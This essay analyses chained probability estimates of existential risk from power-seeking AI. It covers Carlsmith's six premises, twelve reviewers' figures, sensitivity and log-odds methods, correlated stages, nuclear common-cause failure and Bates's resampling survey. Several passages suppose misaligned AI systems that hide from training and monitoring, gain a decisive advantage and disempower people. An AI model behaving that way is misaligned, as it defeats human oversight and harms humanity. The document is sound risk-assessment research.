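The exact product is 5.14%. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit all the premises, which brings the total to 6% or 7%. Dividing the product by 65%, his probability that APS systems become feasible by 2070, gives 7.9%, the risk by 2070 if they do. He called his estimate unstable, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%.

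In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate of the risk over the next half-century had risen to more than 10%, roughly double what it had been thirteen months earlier. He left the original six values in place, so readers can't tell which of them had changed.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He still put the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits. That fits his 2022 figure, but he estimated it directly rather than calculating it from a new set of premises.

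### The same argument in other words

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument in three other ways. The shortest has three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is difficult in the sense above (35%), and deployed misaligned systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%.

The 35% is lower than the original 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives. Without them, Carlsmith thought, misaligned systems are less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. He originally gave an 80% chance of strong incentives and a 40% chance of alignment difficulty given those incentives, which contributes 32 percentage points to the 35%. The other 3 points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, which implies a 15% chance of alignment difficulty in those cases (0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03).

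This version gives a lower total than the longer one because of his 20%, though it should be at least as high. The last three original premises multiply to 24.7%. If APS systems are feasible, the 32% of worlds with both strong incentives and difficult alignment therefore contribute a 7.9% risk alone (32% × 24.7%). The short version gives only 7% (35% × 20%). To match the longer one, the 20% would have to be at least 22.6%.

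The other two versions ask about survival. Carlsmith wanted to know whether it would make a difference to ask how likely we are to be fine instead of how likely we are to be doomed. In the six-premise version, his probabilities that each premise is *false*, given that the earlier ones are true, are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. We can't multiply these, because people avoid this particular catastrophe if even one premise is false. We have to add up the worlds that leave the path at each stage:

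35.0% + 13.0% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%

The second term, for example, is the 65% chance that APS systems become feasible multiplied by the 20% chance that incentives to build them are weak. The third term is the largest after the first, and covers the case where APS systems are feasible and people want them, but alignment turns out not to be so hard.

Carlsmith gets about 95% from both survival versions. This was guaranteed to match his original 5%, because every survival number is 100% minus the corresponding number for catastrophe. He said the exercise probably did little to protect against bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. A much better test would be to ask the survival questions of someone who had never seen the six premises.

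### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews from this group, two of them anonymous. Most reviewers filled in a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that asked for a probability for each premise and an overall estimate. They included Ben Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner (2021), who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate than others. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* used the three-premise version instead, so his final 95% covers the last three stages together.

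| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% (last three together) | – | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
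| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
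| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The computer scientist's tiny probability for catastrophe may come from misreading the premise. The number should be the chance that disempowerment, if it happens, is an existential catastrophe, and almost everyone else put that chance at 70% or higher.

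These twelve estimates are not independent, because the reviewers were responding to a report that already contained Carlsmith's numbers. Four of them gave exactly his 80% for the incentives stage, and Aschenbrenner kept three of the six values unchanged. The reviewers may have agreed with Carlsmith, but people also tend to stay close to a number they have just read.

Wallace and the software engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the first three premises held. The engineer put the same two probabilities at 90% and 10%, expecting warning shots and people's responses to them to prevent failures that serious. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, Wallace's estimate of the risk rises to about 20%, while the engineer's stays at about 2%.

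### Why their totals differ

Thorstad's total is about one in five million, mainly because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. Substituting Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise his total to 0.7%. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he was sceptical that people would be disempowered permanently.

He has continued to press the first objection. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) challenges the theorems that try to express the case for power-seeking mathematically. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. Even if he is right, the weakness of an argument for a claim isn't enough to lower the claim's probability to 0.1%. One also has to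 think the claim very improbable before hearing any arguments for it.

Aschenbrenner arrived at 0.5% by lowering three of Carlsmith's values. He lowered timelines from 65% to 25% because he thought the long-range planning involved was much harder than human-level use of language. Had he kept the 65%, his total would have been 1.3%. He halved disempowerment to 20% because he expected competition to keep misaligned AI in check, as it does with powerful countries and companies. People would have other AI systems to defend their networks, and could intercept chip shipments or fire missiles at data centres if necessary.

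Carlsmith replied, using his comparison to chimpanzees, that AI systems can keep each other in check without leaving people in control. That answers the argument that competition alone would protect people, but Aschenbrenner also expected some of the AI systems to be on our side. Carlsmith granted that these could help, but he thought their help would be a "temporary fix, if it works at all" unless people learned to align APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones. So they disagree largely about how long people could hold off misaligned AI with weaker tools, or with systems they don't fully trust.

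Aschenbrenner's third change, from 95% to 50% for catastrophe, is harder to defend. He argued that people would fight a badly misaligned AI and probably win, so any AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. It might, for example, maximise GDP and neglect opera. But he had already said that his 20% for disempowerment mostly covered catastrophic cases and left out the subtle ones. Halving the total for the same reason counts that reason twice. His second reason, that AI might end up with better values than ours, could justify some reduction. Without any reduction at this stage, his total would be about 1%.

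Levinstein's total is more than twice Carlsmith's, although none of his stage values is very far from Carlsmith's. The biggest difference is in alignment difficulty, which he puts at 65% instead of 40%, but his values for timelines, high-impact failures and disempowerment are also slightly higher. His main objections would not all move the estimate the same way. He wanted Carlsmith to consider the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI and the advantages people have besides intelligence, but also the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

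Kokotajlo expected APS systems much sooner, with a median date of 2030. He thought much of the optimism about AI depended on useful warning shots, which might never come, and he doubted that governments and companies would respond adequately if they did. He therefore gave a 95% chance of disempowerment if high-impact failures occurred. His six values multiply to only 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Unlike most of the others, he didn't treat the product as his answer, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because he thought people more pessimistic than he was deserved some deference.

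Soares's numbers multiply to 77%, which he thought was too low. Of the remaining 23 points, 15 come from the possibility that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. If they are feasible by then, the risk on his numbers is 90%. Soares used his own, broader idea of a dangerous AI instead of the APS definition, so his 85% for timelines isn't strictly comparable to Carlsmith's 65%.

Soares also expected AI to become dangerous suddenly. He thought that an AI mainly needs more intelligence to build a technology that could kill everyone, such as self-replicating nanomachines, and that working out 90% of the design wouldn't give it 90% of the weapon. Few systems would then be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage and still weak enough for people to stop. Carlsmith gives people a 60% chance of avoiding disempowerment after high-impact failures, but Soares thought they would rarely get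 a chance to recover. Carlsmith doubted that technology generally works this way. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and they needed years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He was more persuaded by another of Soares's examples, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't.

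## How far the total moves when one stage moves

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner estimated the same six probabilities, but Kokotajlo's product is about 84 times larger. To see which stages are responsible, we need to know how a product changes when one of its factors does. We can start with the simpler four-stage example, which had arrival at 90%, misalignment at 40%, decisive advantage at 30% and the terminal outcome at 80%, for a total of 8.64%.

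### Halvings and percentage points

Halving any one of these four numbers halves the total to 4.32%. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies this to a three-stage model of extinction, in which a catastrophe must happen, become global and then kill everyone. The paper concludes that people trying to reduce the risk should compare relative changes in each stage's probability, such as halvings, instead of changes in percentage points.

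The effect of a one-point change depends on the stage. If T is the total and p is the stage's probability, the other stages multiply to T/p, so each point added to p adds T/p points to the total. For decisive advantage, T/p is 0.0864/0.3, or 0.288, so raising that stage from 30% to 31% adds about 0.29 points. Raising arrival from 90% to 91% adds a third as much.

| Stage | Probability | Effect of one more point | Total if halved | Total if certain |
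|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 90% | +0.096 points | 4.32% | 9.6% |
| Misalignment | 40% | +0.216 points | 4.32% | 21.6% |
| Decisive advantage | 30% | +0.288 points | 4.32% | 28.8% |
| Terminal outcome | 80% | +0.108 points | 4.32% | 10.8% |

The total is most sensitive to stages with very small probabilities. Thorstad put alignment difficulty at 0.1%. Raising that to 1% adds less than one percentage point but makes his total ten times larger.

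All of this assumes that the other stages stay the same, which may be false if the change comes from something people do. Suppose that better training halves the probability of misalignment from 40% to 20%, but mostly by fixing the AIs that were easy to catch. The misaligned AIs that remain are better at hiding, so the probability that a misaligned AI gains a decisive advantage rises from 30% to 45%. The total is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.8, or 6.5%, which is only a quarter lower than before.

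Halving one risk is also hard to compare with halving another. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, considers one extinction risk of 50% and another of 1%. Halving the first lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and halving the second lowers it by half a point. But if humanity faces a risk of p every year indefinitely, it can expect to last 1/p years, so halving a yearly risk of 50% adds 2 years, while halving one of 1% adds 100. Howes isn't sure which comparison is right.

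### How much room a stage has

No probability can exceed 100%, so raising a stage's probability from p can multiply the total by at most 1/p. The last column of the table shows the result. Becoming certain that AGI would arrive by 2050 would raise the total only from 8.6% to 9.6%, while becoming certain of a decisive advantage would raise it to 28.8%. Stages with lower probabilities can therefore raise the total more, but any stage can reduce it to zero.

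In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10% without saying which premises had changed. On his original numbers, the total would be 5.4% if the catastrophe premise were certain, 6.4% if incentives were, and 7.9% if either timelines or high-impact failures were. So if he was still multiplying the same six premises and changed only one, it must have been alignment difficulty or disempowerment, and he must have raised it from 40% to at least 78%.

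*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes two measures of a safety feature's importance. Roughly, *risk reduction worth* compares the present risk with the risk if the feature worked perfectly, and helps engineers choose what to improve. *Risk achievement worth* compares the present risk with the risk if the feature failed completely, and helps them choose what to maintain. In a simple chain, perfect protection at any stage removes the whole risk, so every stage has the same risk reduction worth. A stage with probability p has a risk achievement worth of 1/p, because complete failure there raises its probability to 1 and multiplies the total risk by 1/p.

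An analyst who puts decisive advantage at 30% is relying on something, perhaps computer security or competition from other AIs, to stop misaligned AIs in the other 70% of cases. If that protection disappeared, the total risk would more than triple. So a stage with a low probability may deserve attention even when nobody knows how to lower it further, because the protection that keeps it low could disappear.

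### When several stages are wrong

If the estimate for each of n stages is too low by a factor of k, the total is too low by a factor of kⁿ. For example, if each estimate should be 1.5 times higher, the total is too low by a factor of about 5 with four stages and about 11 with six.

Errors in the other direction follow the same rule, but an estimate can be too low only by a limited amount because no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose each stage in the example might be wrong by a factor of 2. Halving all four gives 0.54%, a sixteenth of the original total. Doubling all four would push arrival and the terminal outcome above 100%. With those two capped at 100%, the highest possible total is 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 1, or 48%, which is less than six times the original.

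An analyst will probably not make the largest possible error in the same direction at every stage. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. Logarithms let us work out how much, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log T = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The error in log T is therefore the sum of the errors in the logs of the stages. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and the variances of *independent* errors add up. If every stage has the same variance σ², then

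Var(log T) = nσ²

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, describes the size of a typical error. It is σ for one stage and σ√n for the total. So if a typical error at one stage is a factor of k, a typical error in the total is a factor of k to the power √n, compared with kⁿ in the worst case. For four stages and a factor of 1.5, the typical error in the total is a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, which is less than half of the worst case.

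A longer chain still has a larger typical error, but the error grows more slowly than in the worst case. The analyst's errors must also be independent of one another to cancel. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the stages, but they don't correct the estimates of an analyst who trusts AI companies too much and so puts every stage too low.

Carlsmith tested his chain with low and high guesses for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Going from his original 5.1% to 40% is nearly an eightfold increase, but it takes an average factor of only 1.4 across the six premises. The probabilities for incentives and catastrophe were already too high to rise by that much, so others would have to rise by more. Even with the other four premises certain, alignment difficulty and disempowerment would each have to rise from 40% to about 63% if they rose equally.

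He also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range. This narrowed the spread of totals a bit, as expected when some errors cancel, though he warned that the method missed some correlations. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Since one person's estimate can vary tenfold on the same argument, a difference between 4% and 6% in two people's totals probably means very little.

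### Splitting a disagreement into stages

Logarithms also show how much each stage contributes to a disagreement between two people. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 43.5% and Aschenbrenner's to 0.52%. Dividing Kokotajlo's number by Aschenbrenner's at each stage gives six ratios that multiply to 84. The natural logarithms of those ratios therefore add up to the logarithm of 84, which is 4.43.

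| Stage | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Log of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 25% | 3.08 | 1.12 | 25% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.12 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.88 | 0.63 | 14% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 0.33 | 7% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 0.67 | 15% |
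| **Total** | **43.5%** | **0.52%** | **84** | **4.43** | **100%** |

The effect of changing one stage, measured in percentage points, depends on the order in which the stages are changed. Suppose Aschenbrenner adopted Kokotajlo's numbers one at a time. Changing disempowerment first would raise his total from 0.5% to 2.5%, a gain of 2 points, while changing it last would raise the total from 9.2% to 43.5%, a gain of 34 points. In either order, the change would add 1.56 to the logarithm of his total.

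Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo would do best to start with their disagreement about disempowerment. Aschenbrenner expects competition and friendly AI to protect people, while Kokotajlo thinks almost nothing will. Aschenbrenner's figure for this stage is 20%, so raising it to 100% would multiply his total by five, to 2.6%, which is still far below Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo could reach Aschenbrenner's total by lowering only his disempowerment figure, to about 1%.

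Part of the gap may not reflect a disagreement about AI. Aschenbrenner's 50% for catastrophe seems to count some of his optimism twice, and that stage accounts for 15% of the gap. The stage-by-stage split also leaves out whatever led Kokotajlo to estimate 65% overall when his stages multiply to 44%.

The same method works for groups. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey used a modified version of Carlsmith's chain and asked about risk assuming AGI gets built. The average answers multiply to 18.7% for everyone and 29.6% for the experts. The disempowerment stage accounts for 62% of that gap, since the experts put it at 76% and the whole group at 57%. The incentives stage contributes minus 5% because the experts gave it a slightly lower number than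 the whole group did.

The shares can be useless when some contributions are negative. The two analysts in the opening section both reached a total of 8.64%, although one put arrival at 90% and the other at 30%. Their log differences are +1.10 for arrival, −0.41 for misalignment, −0.69 for decisive advantage and 0 for the terminal outcome, which add up to zero. With no gap between the totals, there is nothing to divide into percentages, but the log differences still show where the analysts disagree.

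### Which stage to study and which to change

People who call a stage important may mean that a small error in its probability would change the total a lot, that the probability is very uncertain, or that someone could change it. A different stage may be the most important in each sense.

In the example, an error of a few percentage points matters most for decisive advantage, because that stage has the lowest probability. Someone checking the estimate should therefore start there. Raising the probability of decisive advantage from 30% to 35% would add 1.4 percentage points to the total, while raising the probability of arrival from 90% to 95% would add 0.5.

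But the analyst may already have good reasons for the 30%. Suppose the probability of decisive advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 35%, and the probability of misalignment anywhere from 10% to 70%. Varying decisive advantage alone puts the total between 7.2% and 10.1%, while varying misalignment alone puts it between 2.2% and 15.1%. Misalignment is therefore the better subject for research, if research can narrow its range.

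Research is also more useful when it could change a decision. If a government would ban any project whose risk exceeded 5%, learning the exact probability of a decisive advantage would not change its decision, since every total from 7.2% to 10.1% is over the limit. Learning more about misalignment could, because the totals in its range fall on both sides of 5%.

Bates recommends shifting research from questions such as when AI will arrive to the probability that alignment turns out to be easy, which Bates considers the best early way to tell a low-risk world from a high-risk one. This seems right for the question Bates asked, but the chain assumes that AGI gets built, so the arrival date can have little effect on the answer. Timelines matter much more in an estimate with a deadline. They account for a quarter of the gap between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner.

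Even a very uncertain stage may be beyond anyone's control. In the comments on the forum version of Bates's essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader illustrates this with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball in two steps. The first step picks an urn, with a 10% chance of one that is almost certainly deadly and a 90% chance of one that is almost certainly safe. The second step draws a ball from that urn. With the same probabilities and the same uncertainty, we can remove almost all of the danger if we can affect the first step, but not much of it if we can affect only the second, because the choice of urn has nearly settled the outcome.

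An analyst's 40% for misalignment might reflect uncertainty about how hard alignment is, which research can reveal but not change, or about whether companies will use safety methods that already work, which a law could change. A government can't tell from the number which of these it is dealing with.

Sensitivity tests don't answer that question either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes modelling AI risks with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities, and varying the starting probabilities to find "key levers". This identifies the numbers that most affect the model's result, but not whether people can change them in the real world or what that would take. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their framework for existential risk doesn't yet rank the assumptions that matter most.

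A stage's ceiling can mislead in the same way. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) estimates the value of the future by multiplying an 80% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe by how good the future would then be, which it puts at 10% of the best possible. The product is 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, so the second gain is 36 times the first (72 percentage points against 2). But Forethought thinks that improving the future is probably less tractable than preventing catastrophe, and concludes only that the two are of roughly similar priority.

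Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest choosing what to change by asking which stage's probability we can halve the most times with the resources available. With a large asteroid, for example, people might be able to deflect it or store enough food to survive the impact. But if it hits the Earth and causes a catastrophe, that catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do to change that. More generally, they think a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one.

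A stage with a high probability still deserves close attention. Arrival has the least room to add risk in the four-stage example, but a treaty that lowered it from 90% to 45% would halve the total, just as halving any other stage would. Whether that would be easier than halving the probability of misalignment depends on politics and technology, and can't be worked out from the multiplication.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend spreading a large enough budget over several stages, because the cheapest improvements at each stage run out. Suppose £100 million of alignment research would lower the chance of misalignment from 40% to 20%, and another £100 million would lower it only to 15%. Spending the second £100 million on defences instead would lower the chance of decisive advantage from 30% to 20%. Spending all £200 million on alignment research brings the total down from 8.6% to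 3.2%, while splitting the money brings it down to 2.9%. Their analysis doesn't cover interactions between the stages. If the alignment research left only the AIs that were best at hiding, the defences might achieve much less.

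## Uncertain stage estimates, and stages that rise and fall together

The calculations in the previous section mostly changed one stage at a time, but some facts affect several stages at once. If alignment is hard, developers are more likely to build a misaligned AI, less likely to notice, and less likely to be able to fix it. An analyst who is unsure about such a fact can give every stage a reasonable probability and still get a total that is far too low.

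### Two possible worlds

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires three stages. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The stages are independent of each other given how hard alignment is.

We don't know which world we are in, so each stage has a 50% probability, the average of 90% and 10%. Multiplying the three gives 12.5%. To get the right answer, we have to work out the total for each world before averaging:

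- **Hard:** 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%
- **Easy:** 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

The average is 36.5%, nearly three times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer as long as the analyst uses conditional probabilities.

| Stage | Chance that alignment is hard, given the earlier stages | Probability of the stage, given the earlier stages | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 82% | 41% |
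| Third | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |

The first stage is nine times as likely in the hard world as in the easy one, so if it happens, the chance that we are in the hard world rises from 50% to 90%. The second stage then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the second stage also happens, we can be almost sure that alignment is hard, and the third stage's probability is close to the hard world's 90%.

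The error grows with the number of stages. With six stages instead of three, multiplying the 50% estimates gives 1.6%, while the right answer is 26.6%.

In an extreme case, a jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and you don't know which. The first bean you take has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and so does each later bean if you ignore the ones you have already seen. Multiplying 1/3 by itself a hundred times gives a chance of about 2 in 10⁴⁸ that a hundred beans in a row are blue. The correct chance is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too.

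The three 50%s in the example only limit the total to between zero and 50%. It can't be more than 50%, because the whole chain can't be likelier than its first stage. It could be zero if the second stage happened only in worlds where the first didn't.

### Covariance and common factors

Let X be the chance of the first stage in a given world and Y the chance of the second. Write E[X] for the average of X over the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. Then

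E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the *covariance*, which measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. In each world, X's difference from its average is multiplied by Y's difference from its own, and the covariance is the average of these products. In the hard world both chances are 0.4 above average, and in the easy world both are 0.4 below, so the product is 0.16 in both worlds. The chance of both stages is therefore 0.25 + 0.16, or 41%, as in the table.

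A correct conditional probability already includes the covariance. Dividing the identity by E[X] gives the probability of the second stage given the first:

E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) / E[X] = 0.5 + 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.82

So an analyst who has actually imagined the world in which the first stage happened should not raise the total again to allow for correlation.

The difficulty of alignment is the most obvious common factor in an AI chain, but the speed of progress could matter just as much. Fast progress makes AGI more likely to arrive by the deadline and gives researchers less time to work on alignment. If progress comes in sudden jumps, safety methods that worked on one system may fail on the next, and a misaligned AI may gain a decisive advantage before anyone has built defences against it.

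The competence of institutions also affects more than one stage. A government that can't stop companies from deploying a dangerous system will probably also struggle to respond once the system causes damage. In Carlsmith's chain, weak institutions would raise the probabilities of both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

Some factors make one stage more likely and another less likely. Early accidents may frighten people into being careful, so the worlds with the most visible failures could be the ones where people keep control. Suppose that misaligned AIs are equally likely to be clumsy or stealthy. Clumsy ones have a 90% chance of causing a high-impact failure, but then only a 10% chance of disempowering people, because people have seen the danger. Stealthy ones have a 30% chance of causing such a failure and then a 60% chance of disempowering people. Multiplying the average chances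 for each stage, 60% and 35%, gives a risk of 21%. The correct figure is 13.5%, the average of the 9% risk from clumsy AIs and the 18% risk from stealthy ones. Multiplying the averages overstates the risk here because the covariance between the stages is negative.

The route to AGI could also have this effect. If researchers discovered that the quickest way to build AGI was to copy a human brain in software, its arrival would become more likely, but misalignment might become less likely because the copy would start with human values.

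The positive links are probably stronger overall, because accidents help only if they come early enough and people act on them, whereas not knowing how to control AI makes almost everything harder. But the balance could differ for a particular pair of stages, so an analyst should name the common factor before adjusting for it.

### Pessimists at every stage

A 2023 analysis looked for common factors in the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers by testing whether those who gave a high probability to one of the six premises also tended to give a high probability to another. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If each correlation had been independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of 13 or more positive ones would have been 0.4%.

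The author told readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The 15 correlations aren't independent, since each premise appears in five of them, and a result that would be unlikely by chance can still be due to chance. The author also wondered whether the analysis would have included the calculation if the result had been the opposite. The calculation omitted one of the anonymous reviewers and divided Soares's combined probabilities evenly among the stages they covered, which made him look almost equally pessimistic about all of those stages.

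Even a solid correlation would be evidence about the reviewers more than about the stages. It would show that some reviewers are pessimistic at every stage, which could happen even if they all conditioned correctly but started with different views.

We should still expect one pattern from people who condition correctly. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept the two-worlds example, but the optimist puts the chance that alignment is hard at 20% and the pessimist at 80%.

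| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 26% | 65% | 86% | 15% |
| Pessimist | 74% | 88% | 90% | 58% |

They disagree a great deal about the first stage and hardly at all about the third, because by then both have seen strong evidence that alignment is hard. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner don't follow this pattern. They differ most on Carlsmith's fifth premise, disempowerment, which Kokotajlo puts at 95% and Aschenbrenner at 20%. Perhaps at least one of them failed to update enough on the earlier stages, which is part of Yudkowsky's complaint about long chains. But people can also keep disagreeing at later stages if they disagree about more than one thing, and Aschenbrenner had a separate reason for his low number. He expected competition to hold misaligned AI in check however hard alignment was.

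I find a subtler argument in the same 2023 analysis more convincing than the correlations. People usually estimate AI risk because somebody else has already claimed that it is high. If an early stage happens that you had thought unlikely, you learn that your picture of the world was wrong about something and that the other person's picture predicted it better. You should then trust that person more about the next stage, even if you can't follow their reasoning. Similarly, an investor who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer and loses each time should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if the reasons for the four bets are unrelated.

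Suppose you give each of three stages a 30% chance, whatever happened at the earlier ones. A rival gives each stage a 90% chance, and you think there is a 20% chance that the rival is right.

- **First stage:** 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.
- **Second stage:** if the first stage happens, your trust in the rival rises from 20% to 43%, so you should give the second 56%.
- **Third stage:** if the second happens too, your trust rises to 69%, and you should give the third 72%.

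The total probability is 16.7%, although your own view alone gives only 2.7%. An analyst who only raised each stage's probability to 42% before multiplying would get 7.4%.

The adjustment changes a pessimist's total much less. If you give each stage 90% and have 20% trust in a rival who gives 30%, your total falls by about a fifth, from 72.9% to 58.9%. In the other case, the total became six times as large.

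The analysis supports the argument with a theorem about *logical inductors*, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a fairly simple procedure generates a list of statements that don't contradict the reasoner's axioms, then the probability of the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100% as the list grows. This holds even when the statements are logically unrelated. However, the theorem is about infinite lists, and six stages may be far too few for the effect to be large. In practice, the size of the adjustment depends on the probability you first gave the rival theory. Anybody can invent a theory on which every stage is nearly certain, and most such theories deserve far less than 20%.

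### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers meet the same problem with backup equipment. A power plant may have two emergency diesel generators so that it can safely lose one, but the same bad maintenance could disable both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. In its 2018 guide, NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a formula for the chance that both of two such components fail:

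P(A and B fail) = (α₁Q)² + α₂Q

Q is the chance that a particular generator fails for any reason. α₁ is the share of failures that affect one generator alone, and α₂ is the share with a cause that disables both. The first term covers separate failures that coincide, and the second covers failures from a shared cause.

Suppose Q is 1% and one failure in twenty has a shared cause. The first term is 0.009% and the second is 0.05%, so the plant has a 0.059% chance of losing both generators, or about 1 in 1,700. If all failures were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. Shared causes account for 5% of failures but 85% of the risk of losing both generators. If one generator fails, the chance that the other fails too is about 6% instead of 1%.

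Adding backups doesn't help much when some failures share a cause. If each of ten components has a 1% chance of failing and all failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all ten, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000.

A shared cause can produce different faults. In one case that NRC describes, a generator failed to start in its monthly test because fresh paint had jammed two rods in its fuel system. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, but the regulator still judged that the two shared a problem, because staff had not checked that the equipment still worked after maintenance. The same carelessness could have disabled the other generator in a different way.

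An AI company's safeguards could fail together for a similar reason. Suppose the company trains a model to behave well, tests it before release and monitors it afterwards. Each safeguard would fail in its own way, but the same managers may have rushed all three to meet a deadline, or the staff responsible for them may share a mistaken idea of what a misaligned model would do.

However, AI risk analysts can't use the nuclear numbers. Nuclear engineers estimate α₂ by counting past failures, which nobody can do for AI takeovers. The NRC warns that even the nuclear figures can be too high or too low for a particular event, because they average over many different causes.

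### From empty galaxies to AI risk

In the two-worlds example, each stage has only two possible values. Bates's 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, whose survey appeared in the previous section, uses a range of values for each stage and reaches a much lower risk estimate than most people who work on the subject. The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why we see no signs of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars.

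"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. An astronomer who uses the average, 0.1, for every factor gets a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the astronomer would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time.

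The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages, however uncertain each factor is. The uncertainty only changes the distribution, so that a few crowded galaxies balance many nearly empty ones.

Sandberg and colleagues then did something similar with real estimates. They randomly picked one of the values scientists had published for each factor in the Drake equation, multiplied them and repeated the process. The resulting estimates of the number of civilisations in our galaxy had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% of them were below one. An empty sky would therefore astonish only someone who looked at the mean and ignored the rest of the distribution.

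Bates applied this to AI. The survey replaced Carlsmith's first stage with one requiring that nobody deliberately tells the AI to do something catastrophic, because the question concerned only AI that is out of control. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each stage and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concludes that the risk is probably under 3%, and gives 1.6% as the best single estimate.

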